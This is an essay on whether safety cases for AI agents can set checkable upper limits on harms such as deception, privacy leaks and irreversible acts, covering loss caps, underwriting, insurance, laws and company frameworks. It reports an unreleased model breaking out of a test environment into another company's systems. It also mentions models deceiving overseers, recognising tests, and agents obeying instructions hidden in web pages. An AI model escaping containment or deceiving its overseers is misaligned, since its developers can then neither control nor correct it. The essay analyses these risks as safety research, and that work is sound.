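# Setting upper limits on non-monetary AI harms in safety cases

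## What a safety case argues and what a ceiling on harm would add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways or oil platforms write them to satisfy a regulator, and ideally themselves, that they understand the dangers and have reduced them enough. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) links the spread of safety cases to a shift in regulation, in which the regulator sets a goal and the developer shows how a particular design meets it, because detailed rules go out of date in a fast-changing industry.

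AI changes quickly too, and developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have borrowed the method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power.

Part of the difficulty is deciding how much harm is too much. Financial losses are easier to limit. An AI agent that pays from a prepaid balance cannot spend more than the balance, so its safety case can include a fixed maximum loss. No such figure is readily available when the agent deceives a user, passes on a private message, or permanently deletes a file. Whether those harms can have comparable limits depends first on where a limit would go in a safety case.

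### Objective, argument, evidence, scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means. In the paper's example, the system must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds: who can use the system, what safeguards surround it, and how long before the developer must redo the analysis.

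The scheme requires a reviewer to presume that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. It also requires the objective to concern outcomes. "We tested with the best available methods" can serve as evidence but not as the objective, because it describes a process.

A developer whose model is too weak to do great damage can use what Buhl and colleagues call an inability argument. The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk even when anyone with a free account can use it. In outline, three sub-claims carry it:

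- A model that stays below certain levels of capability ("red lines") cannot cause an event of the size the objective names. The evidence is a documented consultation with the experts who set the levels.
- This model stays below all of them. The evidence is a set of evaluation results and a report from outsiders who tried to break the model.
- It will stay below them for the next year, even as users find better ways to prompt it and connect it to other software. The evidence is a forecast of such gains, with a margin for them in the tests.

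A reviewer can challenge this argument by finding a sub-claim with too little evidence or by showing that the three sub-claims together do not imply the top claim. For example, if the experts overlooked a whole kind of dangerous capability, the conclusion may be false even if the test results are flawless.

Safety engineers have doubts about how AI developers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that developers write the case at the end, about a finished model, and call the model safe because their tests found nothing bad. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are one step among many. Safety cases also have critics in the industries they came from. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that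 they can become mere paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan highlighted that danger. A numerical limit offers some protection against safety cases becoming paperwork, because someone can check whether it has been exceeded.

### From "rarely" to a ceiling

Harm is damage to a person or to something people value. Severity is how bad the damage is if it happens, and probability is how likely it is over a stated time or number of uses. Risk combines the two. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Engineers can estimate a probability, but whether the risk is acceptable depends on who bears it and what they get in return. Habli treats this as a social decision in which the people affected should have a part.

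People in the field sometimes confuse harms with things that make harm more likely. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe raises the probability of harm, but it hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. This confusion matters when setting limits, because a developer could keep the number of inadequate fail-safes below a maximum and still not know how much harm its system does.

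A ceiling is a stated upper limit on a harm. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) cites an example from aviation, the requirement that certain failures should not be expected "in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type". This specifies an event, a period and a population, so an engineer can turn it into a failure rate even though it contains no number.

Suppose a clinic says of the chatbot that answers its patients' questions, "the assistant rarely misleads users". No finding could contradict that claim. The clinic has to settle four things to make it checkable.

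It needs a unit, meaning a rule for what counts as one case. A false statement in a transcript is one candidate. A false statement on which a patient then acts is another, and it lies closer to the harm, but to count it somebody has to find out what the patients did. It needs a period, because a limit that holds in a quiet August may fail in flu season. It needs a population: all patients, or only adults who write in English, since a system that serves the average user well may serve some groups badly. And it needs a confidence level, because the clinic will infer the rate from a sample. The rewritten claim might read:

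> In any calendar month, at most 1 in 1,000 English conversations between adult patients and the assistant contains a false statement about a medicine or an appointment that the patient then acts on. The evidence supports this limit at 95% confidence.

The 95% means, roughly, that if the true rate were above the limit, the assistant would pass a test like this at most one time in twenty.

An assessor can now check the claim, but it is still weaker than it sounds because it limits only the rate at which patients are misled. It permits 200 misled patients a month at 200,000 conversations, and 2,000 if traffic grows tenfold. It also doesn't account for severity, since a missed check-up and a missed course of insulin count as one case each.

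### What a system can reach and what people suffer

Someone who has a plumber in while they are at work can lock every room except the kitchen. This limits exposure, because the plumber can see only what is in the kitchen, and the owner can verify the limit by trying the doors. It does not limit the consequences of what the plumber sees. If a letter from a hospital is lying on the kitchen table, the plumber might never glance at it, or might read it and tell his sister, who is the owner's employer.

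AI agents raise the same problem, with more routes to harm. The online essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses the example of a charity whose agent reads donor records, queries a database and sends email. Say the charity holds 40,000 records and gives the agent an account that can open 500 of them. As long as the permission system works and the agent has no other route to the data, it can leak at most 500 records, however badly the model behaves. Instructing the agent not to disclose confidential information is a much weaker safeguard. The model takes the instruction into account, but according to the essay, such text sets no boundary on what the agent can do. If the agent then passes 10,000 tests without a leak, the charity knows only that it saw no leak in those tests. To claim that the agent *cannot* leak, the charity needs another kind of evidence, such as the permission settings.

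The charity can have a real ceiling of 500 records and still not know how much harm a leak within that ceiling could do. For most donors, a leak might mean some junk mail. For one who gave to a women's refuge and has moved house to get away from somebody, a leaked address could be a matter of life and death. This gap is easy to miss when the harm is monetary. If a prepaid account holds $200, that is both the most the agent can reach and the most the owner can lose from the account. Records and suffering have no common unit, so a limit on records can't be converted into a limit on suffering.

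The gap arises because safety engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that if the boundary is too narrow, the developer overlooks risks it is responsible for, and if it is too wide, the developer has to answer for things it cannot control. Account permissions fall inside the boundary, while the person the donor is hiding from falls outside it. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby insist that the hazards are all in the environment, and that it makes no sense to talk about safety without one. A safety argument about harm therefore needs a claim about the world the system acts on as well as a limit on exposure, and the developer usually knows far less about that world.

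### Which harms belong in a safety case

For most of its history, system safety aimed to prevent only a few harms: death and injury, damage to property and, more recently, damage to the environment. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025) see good reasons for this narrow focus. Nobody disputes that these harms are bad, they are comparatively easy to observe and measure, and the machines of the time could cause few others (a railway signal, for example, could not persuade people to do things).

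Fearnley and colleagues want to add psychological harm. They cite social media as a precedent. Evidence linking the platforms to depression, addiction and disordered eating led lawmakers to widen their idea of safety, and the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". Chatbots can do similar damage in conversation. Fearnley and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which three chatbots promoted eating disorders in answer to 23 per cent of a set of prompts with phrases such as "thinspiration". Psychologists have established ways to measure distress, so an ordinary risk assessment can include psychological harm. Fearnley and colleagues sketch such an assessment using a bow-tie diagram. The unwanted event, here toxic output from a chatbot, sits in the middle. Its causes and the measures against them are on the left, and its consequences and the measures that soften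 them are on the right.

Fearnley and colleagues would leave out systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. These harms build up slowly and indirectly, and they depend on political decisions, cultures and economies as well as on any AI system. No test of a model's outputs will reveal them. Fearnley and colleagues also worry about overloading the discipline, which they liken, following the journalist Reed Albergotti, to making the US agency that protects workers from physical injury prevent workplace discrimination too.

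The practical objection applies equally to ceilings. If an assessor cannot identify a harm or trace it to the system, a numerical limit on it is meaningless. But the distinction that Fearnley and colleagues make does not classify the harms at issue here very well. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, and deliberately include passing frustration. Someone who never learns that their medical file has leaked suffers no distress from the leak, though most people would say that something bad had happened to them. One of the taxonomies that Fearnley and colleagues survey lists privacy violations as systemic harm. Deception may also cause its victim no distress. Irreversibility is a feature that a physical, psychological or any other harm may have, rather than a kind of harm. Habli, a co-author of *Risk of What?*, is less strict in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*,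 arguing that misinformation and privacy violations are serious regardless of which field they are assigned to, and that a safety assessment should include them where they are causally relevant.

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened. It applies a theory by the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that concepts of harm tend to expand over time, outwards to new kinds of thing and downwards to milder ones. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression among children and now covers a single unkind act between adults. In the same way, the paper argues, AI "safety" has expanded outwards to systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards from trauma to low mood. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether this is progress. If everything is a safety issue, the word no longer guides anyone's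 work, and a company may present a general improvement in its model as a safety advance. But a wider concept also obliges the writer of a safety case to specify which harms it covers and for whom.

Some traditionalists define safety broadly. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, complain that AI researchers use "safety" as an umbrella term. But the classical sense they defend covers any unintended consequence that harms the system's environment, and they fault the AI field for ignoring mundane dangers such as unemployment and mistrust of institutions.

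A ceiling would make this dispute less important. Anyone who sets a limit such as "at most 500 records" or "at most 1 conversation in 1,000" has already named the harm, so it matters less whether it is classed as a safety, ethics or privacy issue. Settling the dispute would not tell regulators what the limit should be, and they have few numbers to work with. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI since August 2026, but Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) finds that officials still work with definitions of "safe" that come partly from the companies and are hard to compare. An assessor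 in that position needs to know which non-monetary harms can be given a limit that somebody outside the company could check.

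## How a cap on monetary loss works

Suppose a small firm gives an AI agent a prepaid card with $500 on it and asks it to buy office supplies. The agent might order the wrong paper, fall for a fake shop, or follow instructions hidden in a web page. But the card issuer declines any payment larger than the remaining balance. The $500 is therefore a loss cap, meaning a limit on lost money that holds whatever the AI system does.

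Like the charity's permission settings, the cap depends on the account, not the model. It holds as long as the agent cannot top up the card or run an overdraft. An assessor can check this by reading the card's terms and attempting a $501 payment. If the firm switches models, the cap still holds, whereas a claim based on tests of the old model would need new tests.

The cap covers only money spent through the card. An agent that can send email might accept a supplier's offer of a two-year contract at $900 a month, and the firm may then owe $21,600 while the card still holds $500. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a similar case, in which Air Canada had to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented. A prepaid balance would not have helped the airline, because the chatbot promised the discount without spending anything. The cap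 also does not limit losses from leaked payment details. If the agent finds the number of the firm's ordinary credit card in an old invoice and types it into the fake shop's order form, the thief can spend from that account, which is separate from the prepaid $500.

To claim a cap on its total losses, the firm would have to close these other routes, for instance by blocking the agent's access to stored card numbers and to any channel through which the agent could commit the firm to a deal. The firm would also have to count the cards, since ten agents with a card each can lose $5,000.

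### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

A $500 card suits a firm that can afford to lose $500, but some jobs put more money at risk. An agent that trades shares or exchanges currency must control the money before anyone can tell whether it has done the job well. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for such jobs, called the Agentic Risk Standard. The rules specify who holds the money at each stage and who pays if the job goes wrong. They draw on practices in older industries, where building contractors post bonds in case they fail to finish and online marketplaces hold a buyer's payment until the goods arrive.

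When an agent makes slides or writes a report, the standard treats the fee as the only money at stake, so escrow is enough. A third party holds the fee while the agent works. An evaluator then compares the result with criteria both sides signed, and the fee goes either to the agent's provider or back to the user.

Hua and colleagues put tax filing in this group, which is odd because they also warn that a wrong tax return can lead to penalties, audits and legal disputes. Escrow would refund the user's fee, but the user would still have to pay any fine. The standard sorts jobs by the funds a user hands over in advance, so it can fail to account for a loss that arises later, just as the prepaid card fails to account for the supplier's contract.

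When the agent handles the user's money, the standard adds an underwriter, a party that takes on a risk for a price. In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's software assistant offers a fee of $0.50. The agent that will make the exchange asks for $2. Both sides sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the deadline and the test for success.
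2. The $2 goes into escrow.
3. The agent asks the underwriter to back the release of the $10. The underwriter agrees, for a premium of $0.20, on condition that the agent's provider puts up $1 as collateral, which the provider can forfeit if the job fails.
4. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up its $1. Only then, with approval from Andy's side, does the $10 move.
5. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator checks against the agreement.
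6. If the job has succeeded, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it has failed, Andy gets the fee back and can file a claim. For a failure that the policy covers, the underwriter pays him his loss or the policy's limit, whichever is smaller.

If the provider refuses to put up collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but he has to sign a statement that he bears the whole risk.

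Suppose the $10 disappears, the policy covers all of it, and the provider forfeits its collateral to the underwriter. Andy loses his $0.20 premium, the provider loses $1, and the underwriter loses the remaining $8.80. The standard divides the $10 loss among the three parties but doesn't reduce it. The loss is limited to $10 because Andy released only that much.

### Moving a loss and limiting it

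The underwriter's promise limits only what the underwriter pays. If the agent's mistake costs Andy $50 and the policy's limit is $10, Andy bears the other $40. He also depends on the underwriter having the money to pay the $10.

Hua and colleagues explored this second problem by simulating 5,000 jobs. The jobs failed 15% of the time on average, and a few involved very large sums. When the underwriter set each premium equal to the loss it expected, it finished $1,412 in debt, because the occasional large failure cost more than the premiums brought in. A 10% markup left it $3,419 ahead. But higher prices drove users away. At a 100% markup, the share of jobs covered fell from 45% to 13%, and the reduction in users' losses fell from 61% to 24%. An underwriter that charged no markup and rated every risky job as safe ended up $67,483 in debt. These results show that the guarantee depends heavily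 on someone knowing how often agents fail, which the paper identifies as the bottleneck. The simulation's failure rates are invented, so the figures don't measure how real agents perform.

In the simulation, requiring collateral prevented some failures and helped pay for others. Providers of risky services often refused to put up the money, and some of their users then cancelled, which prevented between 12% and 23% of failures.

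Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, separate the two effects more sharply. They took 1,000 real logs of coding agents, gave each a dollar loss using fixed rules about the kind of action and the value of what the agent could damage, and compared ways of using the logs. Using them to set premiums made prices far more accurate but left the worst losses unchanged. Losses fell only when signs of danger in a log triggered a human review, a sandbox or a stop before the agent acted. The expected shortfall, here the average loss across the worst 5% of cases, then dropped by 72%. Insurers have no history of such claims yet, so the dollar values come from scenarios based on public incidents. This makes the ranking of the methods more trustworthy than the 72% figure.

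A developer who writes "we are insured" in a safety case has given evidence about who will pay for harm, but not about how much harm the system can do. For monetary losses, the difference may not matter much to the victim, since someone who loses $500 and receives $500 is roughly back where they started.

### Why a dollar of capital cancels a dollar of loss

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses bank capital, the reserve a bank holds against losses, to explain how monetary losses can be repaired. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity, argue that a reserve is useful because monetary losses have three properties. They share a unit, so a bank can add them up. A dollar of reserve absorbs a dollar of loss wherever the loss arises. Money that comes in later can make good a loss suffered today.

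Financial mathematicians express the one-for-one offset as a rule called cash invariance:

ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Here X is the uncertain gain or loss on an investment, ρ(X) is the reserve that would make its risk acceptable, and m is an amount of cash. If an investment needs a reserve of $500 and its owner adds $200 in cash, it needs only $300 more. Some texts let X stand for losses, which flips the sign on m. Each additional $200 reduces the required reserve by $200, whether the risk comes from a bad loan or a stolen card.

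Nagaraj and Lee argue that harm by AI agents lacks all three properties. Their simplest argument is that the harms have no common unit. In one session an agent might leak passwords, send money to the wrong account and break a compliance rule. In their view, a developer who sets one exposed customer record equal to $100 only "hides a value judgement inside a constant". They would instead record the harms in a harm vector, a list that gives each kind of harm its own entry and unit.

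Nagaraj and Lee replace capital with containment: human review, rollback, narrow permissions and kill switches. They argue that containment does not absorb losses one for one. Its forms are not interchangeable, since reviewers with spare time cannot restore a deleted database. Nor does any of them remove a fixed amount of harm. Reviewers catch some harmful actions and miss others, rollback reduces the damage by a percentage, and a kill switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. In a simulation of a customer-service agent, Nagaraj and Lee measured value at risk, here the financial loss that a session exceeds only one time in a hundred. When there was hardly any review, adding more reduced value at risk by $4,056 per unit of review. Once reviewers were already checking most of the dangerous actions, the reduction was $589 per unit. The parameters are illustrative, but this decline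 would be expected if reviewers check the most alarming actions first.

But the simulation measures losses in dollars. The diminishing returns come from comparing reviewers with cash, and they would also appear in any bank's fraud department, even though the bank holds capital as well. So this part of the argument shows that a developer can't count safeguards the way a bank counts capital. Whether a reserve could cover a leaked medical file depends on the other two properties.

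The last property is that later money can make a loss good. Where it fails, Nagaraj and Lee see no remedy except making the action impossible beforehand. They argue that holding a reserve cannot un-copy a stolen dataset, recall an irrevocable payment or undo the destruction of a production system. Their proof that prevention is the only remedy assumes that human review cannot intercept the irreversible action. The payment is a weaker example than the dataset, because a reserve can reimburse the sender in full. The catastrophe in their own simulation is also a transfer of this kind, with a median size of $80,000. The stolen dataset is a better example because paying a patient cannot make strangers forget her diagnosis.

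### Does the method extend beyond money?

Hua and colleagues restrict their loss model to money. In a footnote, they call the extension to non-monetary assets "straightforward", though they add that it is "highly context-dependent and personalized". If Nagaraj and Lee are right, no such extension can give the protection that capital gives. Hua and colleagues are also more cautious by the end of their paper, where they write that privacy harm, psychological harm and defamation "lack an agreed monetary metric" and call for research into substitutes that a contract could specify and an auditor could check.

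In one sense the footnote is correct, because escrow, collateral and claims can work for any event to which the parties attach a payment. For example, an underwriter could easily write a clinic a policy that pays each patient $1,000 if the clinic's agent leaks their medical record. If the agent can open 500 records, the underwriter will owe at most $500,000 for a single leak, even if it includes all of them.

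The $500,000, however, is a ceiling on compensation. As with the charity's donors, the same leak could ruin one patient and barely affect another. The clinic could try to set a different sum for each patient, but it would have to know in advance who has, for example, an employer looking for a pretext to dismiss them. Little of the extension is straightforward when the right figure depends so much on the person.

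To support a limit on harm, Hua and colleagues would need a substitute measure that an outsider can verify and that tracks what people suffer closely enough that limiting the measure also limits the suffering. An underwriter would also need to know how often the event happens, which Hua and colleagues' simulation shows is already hard when only money is involved.

Nagaraj and Lee assert that no exchange rate between harms is defensible, but courts award damages for injuries and invasions of privacy, so at least some rates have public authority behind them. To defend their claim, Nagaraj and Lee would have to show that such awards fail to repair the harm, or that people who know all the facts of a case still cannot agree on even a rough figure. Their argument about repair requires only that some harms remain after any payment, and the patient's diagnosis is a fair example.

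Buhl and colleagues' scheme for safety cases presumes that an AI system is unsafe, so a developer who wants to turn a limit on payouts into a limit on harm has to justify the conversion. A reviewer who doubts every possible exchange rate between payouts and harm has enough reason to withhold approval.

### How insurers handle losses that are hard to price

Insurers have to set a figure even when nobody agrees on the right one. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, condensed from a set Berliner published in 1982. For example, an insurer must be able to estimate how likely and how severe the loss is, and the largest possible loss must be bounded. With these conditions in mind, the paper compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers advertise cover for particular failures,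 such as a model that invents facts, while others exclude AI by name. Many older policies do neither, which leaves the insurer exposed to a risk it never priced. The comparison uses public statements, so it records what insurers say they cover, not which claims they would pay.

Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for an AI insurance company, describe the market as of mid-2026. Insurers were selling separate AI policies, covering failures such as data leaks and damage to reputation, with limits of up to $50 million. Others were adding AI cover to existing policies, often with a sub-limit, which is a lower maximum for one type of loss. For catastrophes that cost more than about $50 billion, they expect almost no private cover and look to governments instead.

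To estimate how bad a loss could be, Trout and colleagues would start from the cost of similar incidents without AI. A data breach costs a company much the same whether an employee or an agent caused it. They would add red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, and which they say "bounds the upper end of the severity distribution". This claim is too strong, because the testers find only the most sensitive file they can extract, and a better attacker might extract a more sensitive one. The account permissions, which list every file the agent can open, would give an actual bound.

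Xu and colleagues use the terms of the contract to deal with doubtful losses. Suppose a policy has a $5,000 deductible, a $20,000 limit and a requirement that the customer bear 10% of the remainder. For a $30,000 loss, the insurer subtracts the deductible to get $25,000, reduces that to the $20,000 limit, and pays 90% of it, or $18,000. The customer bears the other $12,000. When logs can only partly verify a claim, as with harm from something a model wrote, Xu and colleagues suggest a sub-limit and a larger customer share of the loss.

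They also reduce the expected claim when the log does not clearly tie the loss to the agent. This makes sense for an insurer, because a claim that nobody can prove will often fail, but it understates the harm. If a chatbot misleads a patient about her medicine and she cannot prove that she relied on the answer, the expected claim shrinks even though her injury is the same. Liability insurance generally has this weakness because it covers what the policyholder would owe. A man who never learns that his medical file has leaked, for example, will not sue. A low premium may therefore mean that an agent does little harm, or that its victims are unlikely to find out.

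Xu and colleagues would ordinarily insure an agent only if it has a defined role, with a fixed type of task, bounded permissions and a history of comparable jobs. An agent that explores freely or sets itself new goals has no such history, so they would withhold cover until its owner narrows the role or sets an explicit cap, or until public authorities take charge of the risk.

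## Limits on harm in current safety cases, company frameworks and laws

Some laws on the largest AI risks now give figures for how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Companies have written frameworks to comply with those laws, and researchers have sketched safety cases whose top-level claim sets a numerical limit. Nearly all of these figures are for deaths, injuries or dollars.

### Deaths, injuries and dollars in the law

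California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

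The definition uses these figures to determine which risks a developer must write about. It doesn't set a limit of 50 deaths, and it attaches no probability or period to the risks. Buhl and colleagues' example of an objective, by contrast, gave a yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people, so a reviewer could at least ask whether the evidence supports it.

The law also counts harm one incident at a time. If a medical chatbot misled a million patients in separate conversations and 200 of them became seriously ill, the total would be four times the Californian figure, but no single conversation would come near it. Misleading a patient is also not on the list of incidents.

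SB 53 addresses deception in two narrow places. Theft by false pretences is one of the listed crimes, and developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. The law does not cover harm to a user who believes a false answer and acts on it, or to someone whose private messages leak, unless the leak leads to one of the listed disasters.

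New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered harms starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it that December brought it closer to California's text.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of harms but sets no numerical thresholds for them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage "systemic risks", which include damage to fundamental rights, and privacy is a fundamental right in EU law. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also lists features that can make a risk systemic, including being difficult or impossible to reverse. But each company defines its own risk tiers, mainly by what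 a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. The Code gives no figure for how much manipulation or how many privacy breaches it allows.

### Capability levels in company frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks, which set different thresholds for severe harm. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations, while the older *Preparedness Framework* remains, according to OpenAI (2026), the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks. The governance framework's threshold is a risk of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. It omits the serious injuries included in California's definition. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophe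 differently.

Whether OpenAI releases a model depends on the model's capability level, not directly on either figure. In the governance framework, a model in the lowest tier for cyber offence gives about as much help as public sources do, while one in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High may not go on sale until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The same rule applies during development to a model that reaches Critical.

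OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra qualifies because it has an ability much like the one that defines the top tier for cyber offence. That definition does not specify a number of victims or an amount of damage.

A developer can test for a capability level before release, when no one has yet been hurt. But the same capability can do very different amounts of harm depending on who has access, what safeguards surround the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, criticises company frameworks for setting thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk.

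A capability test also can't establish an upper limit, because users may later get more out of a model than the testers did. OpenAI's governance framework therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. To compensate, the company adds safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

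When a model's estimated capabilities decide which safeguards it gets, an estimate that is too low leaves it with too few. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023. It also made a new form of monitoring mandatory when training its most capable models, which takes roughly 20% more computing.

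OpenAI's frameworks treat deception mostly as something a model might do to its overseers. The governance framework's tiers for loss of control range from a model that deceives in narrow, heavily prompted tests to one whose evasion no monitor can reliably detect. Harmful manipulation of the public has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and believes that monitoring after release may suit such risks better than testing beforehand. This may be right, since an influence campaign depends on an audience as well as a model. But monitoring can only detect manipulation after it has begun, and OpenAI doesn't give a figure for how much manipulation is too much.

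Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* goes a little further. Its September 2025 version includes a "critical capability level" for manipulation, which a model reaches if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Manipulation is close to deception, but this is still a threshold for ability, and a chatbot could mislead a great many users about their medicines without coming near it.

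Anthropic's policy also relies on capability thresholds, for example for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses harm itself, but in words rather than numbers. It claims, for example, that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report separates reversible from irreversible threats and argues for each that Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm. "Low" and "likely" place a risk on an ordinal scale, a ranking that shows which of two risks is greater but not by how much.

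| Document | What its thresholds count | Deception, privacy and irreversible acts |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deaths, serious injuries, dollars of property damage | Deception as theft, or against the developer; no threshold for privacy or irreversibility |
| New York, RAISE Act | Deaths, serious injuries, dollars of damage | No threshold for any of the three |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers that each company sets | Manipulation is a named risk; privacy falls under fundamental rights; irreversibility is a feature of some risks |
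| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Capability levels, tied to deaths, grave injuries and dollars | Considers whether harm is irremediable when choosing which risks to track |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Capability tiers, tied to deaths and dollars | Ability to deceive is part of loss of control; manipulation has no tiers |
| Anthropic, policy and *Risk Report* | Capability thresholds; harm in words such as "low" | Separates reversible from irreversible threats, without a figure |
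| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Capability levels | One level for manipulation |

Crossing a threshold also needs to have a consequence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin's objection that the third version of Anthropic's policy gave up the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows in advance which tests will be informative, but an assessor can't treat a threshold as an upper limit on harm if the company may carry on after crossing it.

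### A safety case with expected harm at the top

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, come closer to setting a ceiling on harm. They imagine a developer whose AI assistant could help people do something very harmful. The developer can no longer make an inability argument, so it argues that its safeguards keep the risk low. Its top-level claim is that the assistant does not pose large-scale harm above some threshold T "in expectation", meaning on average across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

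To support the claim, the developer must first measure how hard the safeguards are to evade. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent a path to the harm. A red team then tries to get useful answers to those requests despite the safeguards. The developer records how long each member spends and how many requests they get answered. It adds time for obstacles it tests separately, such as losing an account after repeated suspicious requests. The result is a curve relating effort to success at evading the safeguards.

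To estimate how much harm to expect, Clymer and colleagues feed the curve into what they call an uplift model. The model combines two estimates about novices, people with little expertise and less than $30,000 to spend. One is the chance that an attempt succeeds after a given amount of work, and the other is how much work novices will put in before they give up.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose 100 novices a year attempt some kind of attack. Ninety quit after a month, and ten keep going for a year.

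| Situation | Chance of success after a month | Chance of success after a year | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 5% | 0.5 |

The safeguards help mostly by using up the time of people who would have quit after a month anyway. Compared with having no assistant, the safeguarded assistant adds 0.3 successful attacks a year, or six expected injuries a year if each successful attack injures 20 people.

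Clymer and colleagues word their top-level claim in two ways. One version says that the assistant does not *pose* risk above T, and the other that it does not *increase* risk above T. If T is eight expected injuries a year, the total with the assistant on the market, ten, exceeds T, but the increase, six, does not. The uplift model calculates the increase, so it supports the second version. Limiting only the increase seems fair to a developer, who did not cause the attacks that would have happened anyway, but a reader of the safety case should know which quantity has the limit.

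The developer must also keep the risk below T as attackers discover new methods. The red team continues its work after release, and the developer forecasts the risk a month ahead, including for the case where the safeguards suddenly stop working. If the forecast risk approaches T, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within the month. Clymer and colleagues describe the month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer needs.

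So the limit holds only if somebody notices a problem and reacts in time. It also depends on several assumptions about the tests. The requests must represent what real attackers would ask for. The red team must be more competent than the average novice, with competitive resources and good incentives. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use. The model must also behave in the test as it does in use, which it may not do if it recognises the test. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the true risk may be above T even though the estimate is below it.

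Clymer and colleagues say in a footnote that the safety case does not depend on a particular metric of harm, and suggest yearly fatalities or financial damage. The arithmetic works with any quantity that can sensibly be added and averaged. A developer could replace "people injured" with "people whose medical records leak" and do the same multiplication.

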